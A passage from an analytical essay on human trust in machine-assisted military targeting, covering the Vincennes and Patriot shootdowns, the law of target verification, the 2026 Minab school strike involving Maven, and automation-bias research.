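On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. Its Aegis combat system, which links radar, displays and weapons, had tracked the airliner since take-off. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification. If so, the disaster would be a case of algorithm aversion.

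The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, does not support that account. According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), the system's recordings show a contact climbing steadily from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military aircraft. They also show its replies to IFF ("identification friend or foe"), in which a ship sends a radio signal and the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. Flight 655 answered only in Mode III, which airliners use but military aircraft can use too. The radar operators couldn't tell how big the contact was. An operator first labelled it "unknown-assumed enemy". Aegis's data was accurate and fitted an airliner, but the system never identified the contact as one. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in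 his endorsement of the report that identifying the type of aircraft was still a matter for human judgement.

The "F-14" label came from a misread device. The ship's identification supervisor queried the contact with a separate IFF unit, which has a listening window that an operator must move by hand as the aircraft moves. He left the window near the airport for almost 90 seconds, and the unit showed a military (Mode II) reply with a code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty's team thought a military aircraft on the ground could have sent it, since radio signals were travelling unusually far that day. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator added that label to the contact on the large screen in front of the captain. The captain could now read "F-14" on an Aegis display, although the system's own data on the contact contained no Mode II reply.

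In the last minute the crew also got the altitude wrong. The large screen couldn't show altitude, but individual consoles could, and the recordings show that the aircraft kept climbing until the missiles hit. One operator kept reporting that it was descending, and the officer advising the captain on air defence passed this on as fact without checking the read-out in front of him. The inquiry suggests that the operator swapped range and altitude, or that under stress he unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected.

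The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* instead says that the captain, Will Rogers, asked about the contact by its old track number, 4474, which the computer had since reassigned to an American jet. In this account, the answer he received, descending at 450 knots, was true of the jet. The inquiry's timeline lends this some support, because an operator briefly selected 4474 about two minutes before the missiles hit, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. The inquiry ruled out a mix-up of tracks in the data link between ships, but somebody could still have used an old number.

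Rogers also counted departures from routine as signs of a threat. The airliner had left 27 minutes late. It was three to four miles off the centre of its air corridor, it flew lower than the airliners he had seen before, and its crew didn't answer warnings. All of this had a harmless explanation. The corridor was 20 miles wide, though the ship's display drew it as a single line. The aircraft was low because it had just taken off. Its pilot was probably busy with air traffic control, and it was unclear which aircraft the warnings were meant for. The deviations also wouldn't have helped much to tell airliners from fighters because, as Crowe observed, an attacker might prefer to fly inside a corridor if that confused the target.

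Past experience may also have misled the crew. In the month before, American ships in the Gulf had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A crew that judged by these challenges would think airliners were rare, although more than 1,000 a week flew over the area.

The frigate USS Sides was 18 miles away and tracking the same aircraft. Two of the frigate's operators thought it was a scheduled pilgrim flight, and the captain judged it to be no threat. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he assumed that the Aegis radar gave the Vincennes better information than he had, so he did not pass on his view. The one clear instance of over-trust in Aegis was therefore on the Sides, and it deprived Rogers of a correct independent opinion.

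Senior officers disagreed about how much the mistakes mattered. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, wrote that the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought the correct altitude was unlikely to have changed the decision, because the aircraft was still approaching and still silent. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe had at first told the public that the aircraft was diving and outside its corridor, so the Pentagon's initial account repeated the crew's errors.

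Algorithm aversion is a poor name for what happened, because the crew neglected accurate data but relied on a stray reading from another machine, as well as on one another's reports. The inquiry couldn't recover which read-outs the captain and his closest advisers had selected on their own consoles, so nobody knows exactly what they saw.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the Patriot cases, the machine itself misclassified the aircraft. On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base, killing both men on board. The battery's display showed the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar emissions, so the crew believed they were the target.

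The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains how an aircraft could be classified as a missile. The Patriot computer recognised missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met them when it began its descent. Although the computer applied written criteria, the result resembles that of a classifier that gives an unfamiliar object the nearest label.

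The lack of an IFF reply also contributed to the mistake, because the criteria treated it as stronger evidence of a threat than it was. The inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had failed, most likely through a loss of power that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The battery could have tried a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, but it had not loaded the codes. A missing reply could therefore mean an enemy missile, a broken transponder or a gap in the battery's own preparation. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises.

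The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It had taught them to recognise generic threats, but not false alarms. Much of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider airspace. The Ministry of Defence says that if they had delayed, the Tornado's flight path would have changed and the system would probably have reclassified it.

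In April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the aircraft for an Iraqi missile.

The same Patriot system had done its main job well, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of the nine caused any damage. But coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same month. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, the Defense Science Board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could kill somebody. The board concluded that largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for this war, and it recommended giving operators more control.

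Official accounts emphasize different causes. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), a report of Central Command's findings, attributes the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and notes that the Patriot crew followed their rules. The British inquiry lists the transponder as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concern the Patriot system or the way its crew used it. The British list is more convincing, because the broken transponder was fatal only in combination with broad criteria and a crew who had learned to fire early. The think tank CNAS (2017) also describes a mix of human and machine failures.

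| | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft | An airliner climbing after take-off | A friendly jet descending to its base |
| The system's data | A climbing contact that replied in Mode III | A contact with a missile-like flight path and no IFF reply |
| The label | Operators entered "F-14" | The computer assigned "anti-radiation missile" |
| The crew's mistake | They misread or neglected accurate data | They accepted a wrong classification |
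| Time to decide | About 3 minutes 40 seconds from the captain's first warning | About a minute |

Relying more on the system's data might have saved Flight 655, but the Patriot crew relied on their system too much. A general instruction to trust machines more, or less, would have helped only one of the two crews. It would have been more useful for both to know which items on their screens were measurements and which were conclusions. Altitude was a measurement, while "F-14" was one man's inference and "anti-radiation missile" was a computer's, but a screen can make all three look equally reliable.

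### When a contact stays ambiguous

An approaching aircraft gets closer while a commander waits to identify it. Flight 655 was covering about six miles a minute. Rogers had told his headquarters that he would fire at 20 miles, but he held off because he had no electronic signals confirming that the plane was a fighter, and he fired at about 10. Waiting gave him roughly another minute and a half, but the most important report he received in that time, that the plane was descending, was false.

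The value of waiting can be written with the symbols used earlier for deciding whether to attack: *p* for the probability that the contact is a valid target, *F* for the harm of striking something that is not and *M* for the harm of letting a threat go. Let *r* be the chance that waiting reveals what the contact is, and *l* the chance that a real threat gets through because of the delay. If the crew would otherwise fire now, waiting is the better choice when

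*r*(1 − *p*)*F* > *plM*

If a contact is as likely to be hostile as not, and another minute has an even chance of settling its identity but a 10 per cent chance of letting a real attack through, waiting is better unless a missed threat would be more than five times as bad as a mistaken strike. For the Patriot crew in Kuwait, *M* was high because they thought a missile was coming for them, but *r* was also high because the Tornado was about to change course. They could not have known this, and their training had not prepared them to consider it. The calculation also assumes that whatever the crew learns is true, which was not the case on the Vincennes.

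Checking with another sensor can be quick, and a radio call to the Sides would have taken seconds. Sometimes, though, no other sensor is available. Fogarty considered a visual check the only positive means of telling an airliner from a hostile aircraft, but the Vincennes had no fighter overhead to make the check, and sending a fighter into a possible attack puts its crew at risk. More observers help little if they share the same error, as the two Patriot batteries and the command centre did with the F/A-18.

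If the machine abstains, the object has to wait for a person to review it, and an autonomous weapon that abstains may lose a real target. Abstention protects people only if "unknown" leads to a different procedure from "hostile". On the Vincennes, the unknown contact was already assumed to be an enemy. Crowe argued that Rogers would have had to treat it the same way even without the F-14 label, as long as it remained a possible threat. A military that adds an "unknown" label to its software therefore has to decide what its crews should do when they see it, and give them time to do it.

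Firing ends the danger if the contact is hostile, and holding back has sometimes been fatal. An Iraqi aircraft's missiles killed 37 sailors on the frigate USS Stark in 1987, and the inquiry lists that attack among the reasons for Rogers's decision. But a crew may have only moments to correct a mistaken shot. On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both aviators ejected safely, according to Fabey's *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* describes friendly markings appearing on what the Navy had taken for an anti-ship missile, and a voice on the radio asking the ship to stop shooting. Investigators found that the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

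## Checking that a target is valid on the day of the attack

Correctly identifying a target does not settle whether the law allows an attack on it. A lorry carrying shells can look the same from above as one carrying flour, and a soldier who was a lawful target a minute ago may have thrown down his rifle and raised his hands. Somebody has to check that the target is lawful close to the moment of the attack, because its status can change.

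### What the law requires

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and covers wars between states. Article 52 sets two conditions for treating an object as a military objective. The object must contribute effectively to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A bridge that carries the enemy's supplies normally meets both conditions. If the front moves away and only farmers cross the bridge, it may meet neither, even though it looks the same. "Use" means what people do with an object now, and "purpose" means what they intend to do with it later. A school therefore becomes a military objective when troops set up a headquarters in it, and it can regain its protection when they leave.

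Members of the enemy's armed forces are lawful targets even when they are asleep or far from the front, except for medical staff and chaplains. Civilians are lawful targets only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Firing a mortar counts, and so does directing its fire by radio, but growing food for the gunners doesn't. Lawyers disagree about a farmer who fights every night and ploughs every day. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the Geneva Conventions, holds that he regains his protection from attack each morning unless he has a continuing combat role in an armed group. The US government objects that this lets a regular fighter move in and out of protection as it suits him. The dispute affects what software could contribute, because months of phone records may help to show that a man belongs to an armed group but can't show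 whether he is taking part in the fighting this afternoon.

Article 41 forbids attacks on fighters who have surrendered or are too wounded or sick to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape. A soldier who is running away hasn't surrendered, and a wounded soldier who keeps shooting can still be attacked. The protection also covers anyone the attacker should have recognised as out of the fight. Failing to see raised hands would be a weak excuse if the attacker had chosen a camera too coarse to show them.

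When there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. When there is doubt about whether troops are using a building that normally serves civilians, such as a school (one of the treaty's examples), the attacker must presume that they aren't. These rules help only if somebody has a doubt, and people may not doubt a target when the label on a screen or the entry in an old file shows no uncertainty.

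Under the rule of proportionality, an attack on a valid target is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The commander has to judge this beforehand with the information available, so a terrible result doesn't by itself prove a breach. The law sets no fixed ratio between harm and advantage. Destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a city may justify a risk to nearby civilians that destroying a lorry full of tents would not. Attackers must also choose weapons and timing that reduce the harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military one. If a building has no military role, the law forbids aiming at it, however few people are inside.

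### The powers outside the treaty

Russia, China, Britain and France are parties to the Protocol. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it but never ratified it, and India, Israel and Turkey have not joined. Some of its rules may still bind these states as customary law, meaning rules that states generally follow because they believe they must. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) treats the duty to verify targets as customary law. So does Human Rights Watch in its analysis of the 2026 war in Iran, where custom matters because none of the three main belligerents is a party to the Protocol.

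The United States accepts that it must distinguish civilians from military targets, respect proportionality and take feasible precautions, but it differs from other states on some of what these rules require. It counts objects that sustain an enemy's war effort, such as oil exports that pay for it, as contributing to military action, while the ICRC and many states consider the link too remote. In its Law of War Manual, the Pentagon used to deny that customary law included a presumption of civilian status. Since July 2023 it has instructed commanders in the manual to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives. An American planner in 2026 therefore worked under an instruction fairly close to the Protocol's rule on schools.

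In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court treated the rule on civilians who take a direct part in hostilities as customary law. Sari notes that the court called for thoroughly verified information about the person's identity and activity before an attack, and said the attacking army bears a heavy burden.

### How sure an attacker has to be

Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is a military objective and that no other rule protects it. The duty can apply to anyone from a commander-in-chief to a single soldier with some discretion over the attack. Feasible means practically possible in the circumstances, which include the risk to a reconnaissance crew and other demands on scarce drones. The ICRC's drafts would have made attackers ensure that every target was military, but states rejected that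 as unrealistic and agreed to a duty of effort. An attacker who checks properly and is still wrong may therefore have complied. Failing to check may be a breach even if the attacker's guess turns out to be right, just as over-trust can occur without a bad outcome.

States disagree about how certain an attacker must be, after checking, that a target is lawful. Sari collects the official positions. The ICRC's commentary asks attackers to seek more information even when the doubt is slight, which critics consider impossible in a war. Britain gives a target the benefit of the doubt only when the doubt is substantial. Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty, and the United States asks for a good-faith belief based on more than speculation. Read literally, Norway's wording would permit a strike at 51 per cent certainty,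 which few commanders would want to defend if children might be in the building.

Sari thinks the certainty required should depend on the military advantage and on the harm a misidentification would do, so it is a mistake to look for one fixed threshold. This view is close to the earlier formula, which weighs a wrongful strike against a missed threat. Sari's view also means that an engineer can't translate "reasonable certainty" into one confidence score for every kind of target.

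Lack of time can make it unfeasible to check a target, but the attacker's own choices may have caused the shortage. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an armed force can't choose a method of warfare that leaves less time for verification and then use the lack of time as an excuse. This seems right when the attacker chose the date of the strike, but it applies less easily to defence against an incoming missile, because the enemy determines how much time there is.

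### What sensors can show

A machine can measure much of what is needed to verify a target. The remaining questions are usually about what people are doing inside or around an object, and why.

| Question | What a sensor may show | What somebody still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Is this military equipment? | Shape, heat or a radar signal | Whether it is a decoy or a wreck |
| Are troops using this building? | Vehicles, aerials, guards at a gate | Who is inside now, and what they do there |
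| Is this civilian taking part in the fighting? | An object like a rifle, movement towards the front | What the person is doing with it; farmers carry guns too |
| Has this fighter surrendered? | Raised hands, a white cloth | Whether an unclear gesture means surrender |
| Is this fighter too badly hurt to fight? | A body lying still | Whether the person is unconscious or taking cover |
| Would the civilian harm be excessive? | People in the open | How many are indoors, and what the strike would achieve |

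Sari compares two Israeli weapons that differ in how well a sensor match shows that a target is lawful. The Harpy, the drone that homes in on radar emissions, compares each signal it receives with a stored library of hostile air-defence radars. The signal itself puts the object in the category of lawful targets. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb with image recognition. A pilot normally assigns it a target, but Sari imagines a version that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and self-propelled guns. That version would look for visual features it had learned from examples, which are only a proxy for what makes an object a lawful target. Its reliability would depend on how good the proxy is, since an irrigation pipe on a truck can have those features without being a lawful target.

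The Harpy is the easier case, but its library doesn't show whether a family lives beside the radar. Staff have to judge that from other information, without knowing in advance which radar the weapon will hit. Sari concludes that nobody can complete the proportionality assessment until the weapon has selected its target.

Surrender is even harder to recognise. A classifier that identifies soldiers by their uniforms and rifles may still label a man a soldier when he is holding his rifle above his head. Engineers could train another detector to look for raised hands or a white cloth, and this could save lives if the system stopped whenever it detected one. But it would be dangerous to treat a lack of detection as proof that a man is still fighting, since even a useful detector might miss a tenth of surrenders. The same applies to software that looks for playgrounds or ambulances.

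Human Rights Watch objects more generally that statistical inference can't replace the contextual judgements the law requires, because the decision-maker applies the law to a representation of the situation that may be wrong in ways the screen doesn't show. Paper maps and typed intelligence summaries could also contain errors that their readers couldn't see. The objection is strongest where staff can't trace an entry back to the photograph or report behind it, or don't have time to.

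### The four elements of verification

Sari divides verification into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, characterising the target legally and individuating it. Individuating the target means confirming that what is about to be hit is what staff have checked. An attack on a suspected headquarters in a farmhouse would involve all four tasks.

Staff first gather drone video, intercepted calls and an informant's report about a farmhouse. To assess reliability, they ask how old the video is, whether the informant has been right before and whether the calls independently support his story or only repeat it. They then characterise the farmhouse using the two-part test: it must contribute to military action, and destroying it must bring a definite advantage. It meets both parts if officers are directing troops from it. Just before the strike, the crew individuate the target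 by checking that the building under the aim point is that farmhouse and not the one across the lane.

Any of these can fail while the others succeed. A guided missile may hit the exact building in the file, and the legal analysis may be correct, but the officers may have already moved out. Software is most obviously useful for gathering information and for matching an object to its description. Sari considers reliability harder to automate, because the credibility of a source often depends on judgements that are hard to turn into rules. Some parts of the task are simpler to automate, such as comparing the date of a photograph with today's date.

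Verification also has to continue until the attack. The British manual requires staff to keep target lists under constant review and gives the example of a headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation has left. Danish and Norwegian manuals state that putting a target on an approved list doesn't discharge the duty. In NATO's procedure, the legal check at headquarters may come weeks before the strike and is based on the file's description of the target. The people carrying out the attack therefore have to make a positive identification shortly before it. But Sari cites the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof's warning that a formal positive identification may rest on one intelligence source that doesn't reveal whether the object is lawful to attack.

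An autonomous weapon does part of this checking after launch, when it matches a particular object to the type of target that people have approved. Sari infers that the operator can't finish verifying the target when activating the weapon, but he reads the ICRC as suggesting that the operator must finish before launch.

### Vetting the intelligence and validating the target

American practice separates vetting from validation. In vetting, analysts from the wider intelligence community check whether the information behind a proposed target is accurate. In validation, staff decide whether attacking the target would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the military's own orders on when to use force. Vetting covers Sari's assessment of reliability, and validation covers the legal characterisation.

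A lawyer can approve a disastrous strike without making any legal mistake when validating the target. If the file describes a building as an enemy naval facility, the two-part test will normally make it a lawful target, even if children now have lessons there. Vetting is meant to catch such errors by checking the description itself, but American doctrine makes it optional, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

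An accurate target list can become unreliable as it ages. If 1 per cent of listed sites change their use each year and nobody updates the entries, about 10 in 1,000 will be wrong after one year and 68 after seven (1 − 0.99⁷ is about 0.068). The real rate of change is unknown and surely differs between a missile silo and an office block. A better vehicle detector would not fix these errors, because the buildings are still at the listed locations and only their use has changed.

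The problem is older than targeting AI. In May 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three people. The bombs hit the building the crew aimed at, but planners had mistaken it for a Yugoslav arms-procurement agency. The databases that should have alerted them still listed the embassy at its former address.

### How the school at Minab became a target

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran, two US Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* is the fullest public account of the causes, and draws on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's internal investigation. It reports that more than 150 people died, including at least 123 children. Reuters (2026) reported in March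 that Iranian officials said 168 children had died, and Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died.

The mistake began with an outdated description of the site. The school stood on land that used to belong to an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps compound, and American intelligence had classified the whole site as military years before. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances had cut the school off from the base by about 2017. The school operated openly, and an image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

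In 2019 an American analyst noticed the changes and recorded them, but in a system not connected to the main database the military uses to develop targets. According to The Decoder, staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. The database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in data, and its automated replacement is years late. During the war in Syria, some American target data was 10 or even 20 years old.

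The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, when the walls and the playground were already there, so its age can't fully explain the mistake. Either nobody examined the images closely, or nobody compared them with older ones, and the label "military" may have made both checks less likely.

In late February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that this order left less time to finalise targets. US Central Command (Centcom) wanted to cripple the Revolutionary Guard's navy before Iran could respond. Staff entered the Minab site into Maven under its old classification, and it appeared among the system's recommended targets for the first day.

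In earlier wars, staff took hours to prepare a list of proposed targets, including working out how each one served the aims of the operation. With Maven, they did much of this in several minutes. Some Centcom personnel expected the software to flag stale information or inconsistencies in the intelligence about a target, but the investigators could not say why. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts said that the government keeps primary responsibility for the quality of the data, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

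After a drone strike in Kabul killed 10 civilians in August 2021, the Pentagon built up civilian-harm teams, which map the civilians around a target and suggest less dangerous ways to attack it. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut these teams by roughly 90 per cent, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews had become routine but weren't compulsory. The officials did not know whether a review would have exposed the mistake. It had a fair chance of doing so, since its purpose is to establish who is near a target, and there was a playground at Minab.

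Amnesty International found that guided weapons also struck 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. Those strikes may have had lawful targets, but a planner who knew about the school would have had to weigh the danger to the pupils before attacking anything in the compound. The false entry therefore kept planners from considering proportionality in those strikes, as well as from doubting whether the school building itself was a valid target.

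### Human error or over-reliance on Maven

Three weeks after the strike, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign blamed human analysts, Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. In their view, a fixed site like Minab would have come from a list compiled over decades, whereas AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Analysts missed the changes on the satellite images, and either missed public information about the school or failed to record it. Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that software able to search the internet and compare images would probably not have made this mistake.

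A Palantir spokesperson told the Los Angeles Times that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir has an interest in saying so, but nothing public contradicts its claim about the software. No source describes Maven misclassifying an image of the school or generating the military label itself.

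The officials in the Pentagon inquiry make a different charge, that some staff relied too much on the AI in Maven. They list this alongside the bad data, the rush and the missing civilian-harm team. Their involvement gives them better access than Albergotti's sources had in March. But they are anonymous and shared only part of what they knew, so readers can't check whether they weighed each cause correctly.

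These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The false description came from people and their databases, and over-reliance would help to explain why nobody caught it in February. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues roughly that AI didn't necessarily create the faulty intelligence, but helped to turn it into an attack very quickly, with fewer chances to verify it. Völkerrechtsblog, another international law blog, published similar doubts about whether human error can be separated from a system that shapes how people handle intelligence.

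If staff skipped a check because they thought Maven was making it, they over-trusted the software and made an error of omission. This could have happened even if Maven didn't malfunction, because it apparently had no function for making that check.

How much this contributed to the deaths is much less certain. People had repeatedly reviewed the building without Maven's speed and left its entry unchanged. The hours that Maven saved had previously gone largely into preparing lists and matching targets to aims, so restoring them wouldn't necessarily have led anyone to look for a school. Albergotti's sources describe one more opportunity to catch the mistake, a human review of each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers could ask for a computer comparison of satellite images, the tool best suited to finding subtle changes, but only after someone had noticed an anomaly.

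Press TV's *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026) relays a CNN story that senior commanders bypassed database warnings about out-of-date intelligence on targets in Iran. Press TV is Iran's state broadcaster and hardly neutral, and its summary doesn't establish that such a warning appeared in Maven or reached the staff who handled Minab. If it did, those staff had less reason to assume that the absence of a warning meant the data was current, and the commanders' mistake was to disregard a correct warning. Some people could have expected too much of the software while others ignored database warnings.

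The shortage of time is a poor excuse on any of these accounts. The United States chose the day of the attack, and the school had been visible in satellite images for years. A commander may reasonably accept some uncertainty to preserve surprise, but checking those images wouldn't have warned Iran. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target. The Decoder reports that Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could already barely find people to do the work in 2017.

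The Pentagon's own report was still unpublished in September 2026, although officials said it had been nearly complete for several months. Outsiders don't know whether anyone vetted the intelligence on Minab. One former senior intelligence official could not imagine a commander skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign. Outsiders also don't know what Maven displayed about the site, including the date of its information, or what the last reviewers saw. If someone opened the satellite images and missed the playground, that would point to ordinary human error. The case for over-trust would be much stronger if nobody opened them because the entry had come through Maven without a warning.

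After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. Some Centcom staff had believed in February that the software was already doing something close to this. A person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the new function had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many stale entries it misses, so its users can't know how much checking an unflagged target still needs.

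## Recognising when an operator trusts the machine too much

Before the strike on the Minab school, some Centcom staff expected Maven to warn them about outdated intelligence, and the investigators couldn't explain why they expected this. Research on automation suggests several reasons people expect too much of a machine, but nobody has established which applied at Minab.

### Why people stop checking

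An operator who has seen 100 correct recommendations in a row is likely to relax. But a machine that is wrong 3 per cent of the time will produce such a run about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ is about 0.05), so her experience doesn't rule out an error rate that would be alarming in a system that nominates targets. She may not know that all 100 were correct, either. If nobody finds out what was in the buildings her unit hit, she may hear of no mistakes whether the system is good or bad.

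Checking also takes effort every time and rarely seems to achieve anything. If one recommendation in 200 is wrong and an operator reviews 40 a day, she will get a wrong one about once every five days. On the other four days she could skip every check without consequences, so skipping can easily become a habit.

A heavy workload can produce over-trust even in someone who doubts the machine. An analyst who receives 240 recommendations in an eight-hour shift has at most two minutes for each. If a proper check takes five minutes, she can do only 96. When her commander expects an empty queue by evening, she has to decide the other 144 without one, and accepting is usually quicker than rejecting. Time pressure has a similar effect, except that the operator can't leave the decision for the next shift. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute and believed a missile was coming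 at them, so checking must have seemed more dangerous than trusting the display.

The way a system presents its output also affects how much an operator trusts it. A language model can turn a doubtful detection into a confident paragraph that reads like a colleague's considered opinion, even when the only evidence is one blurred image. Kahn and colleagues note that adding an explanation can increase misplaced trust if it is simplistic or hard to follow, especially among people who know little about AI.

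Fear of blame can also affect whether an operator accepts the software's recommendation. If she rejects it and a launcher escapes, the log will contain her decision to overrule the software, whereas if she accepts a bad recommendation, she can point to the software, its developers and the officers who bought it. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action. In a system that proceeds unless somebody objects, this tendency favours letting the machine's choice stand. Where each strike needs her signature, it could make her more hesitant to approve one.

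Handing a task to a machine isn't always a mistake. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of an F/A-18 taking off from an aircraft carrier. The Navy tells pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during the catapult launch, because the flight computer sets the angle better than they can and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilot still monitors the launch. Kahn also argues that merely putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. The Navy has much better grounds for its confidence than a targeting cell usually has, because launches resemble one another far more than targets do and a failed launch is obvious at once.

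### Why better software can let more errors through

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. The likely reason is that people who regularly see a machine fail keep looking for failures.

The effect can outweigh an improvement in the software. The table shows what might happen to 1,000 recommendations. The catch rates are invented, but they fall as accuracy rises, as one would expect from the review.

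| Accuracy of the software | Wrong recommendations | Share the reviewer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 80% | 20 |
| 95% | 50 | 40% | 30 |
| 99% | 10 | 10% | 9 |

Raising accuracy from 90 to 95 per cent lets more errors through, because the reviewer's attention falls faster than the number of errors. At 99 per cent fewer errors get through, but the reviewer catches only one in ten. If the unit then moves to unfamiliar terrain and accuracy drops back to 90 per cent, a reviewer who still catches only a tenth of the errors will let 90 through, more than four times as many as when the software was new and she distrusted it.

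The errors that remain in a good system may also be harder to spot, since developers tend to find the glaring ones first. Kahn and colleagues observe that current AI often fails by producing something plausible but false. A bored analyst would notice a box around an empty field, but might not question one around an irrigation pipe.

### Following a robot in an emergency

People sometimes follow a machine that they have just watched fail. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment with 42 volunteers, most of them college students. A robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot", steered by a hidden researcher, led them to a conference room. For some volunteers it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles, and for several others it stopped and an experimenter said it had broken down.

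The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door, the robot was pointing them to an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had entered through. In the main experiment, all 26 participants followed it, although half had seen it guide people badly a few minutes earlier (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016, *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios*).

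The team also ran exploratory trials with other kinds of failure. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit. Most people didn't leave by the safe way they had come in, and some of them headed for the dark room. Robinette told R&D World that only three of the study's 42 volunteers used the marked exit.

People had some reason to follow the robot to the back exit, since smoke was filling the corridor and a robot built for evacuations might well lead to another way out. The dark room is stronger evidence of over-trust, but the exploratory trials had at most 16 participants in total. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot Guided Evacuation* (2023) reports a later experiment with 112 people, in which about 95 per cent followed a robot to a more distant, less familiar exit when an unexpected smoke alarm went off. This makes it unlikely that the earlier volunteers were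 unusually obedient, but it doesn't show over-trust, because the robot led people to a safe exit.

The emergency may explain why people in this experiment trusted a robot that had made mistakes, since people in earlier simulations without a realistic emergency did not. The researchers suspect that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure, but the experiment didn't test this. If they are right, a soldier who sensibly distrusts a machine in training might still obey it in an emergency.

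### Random advice about whom to kill

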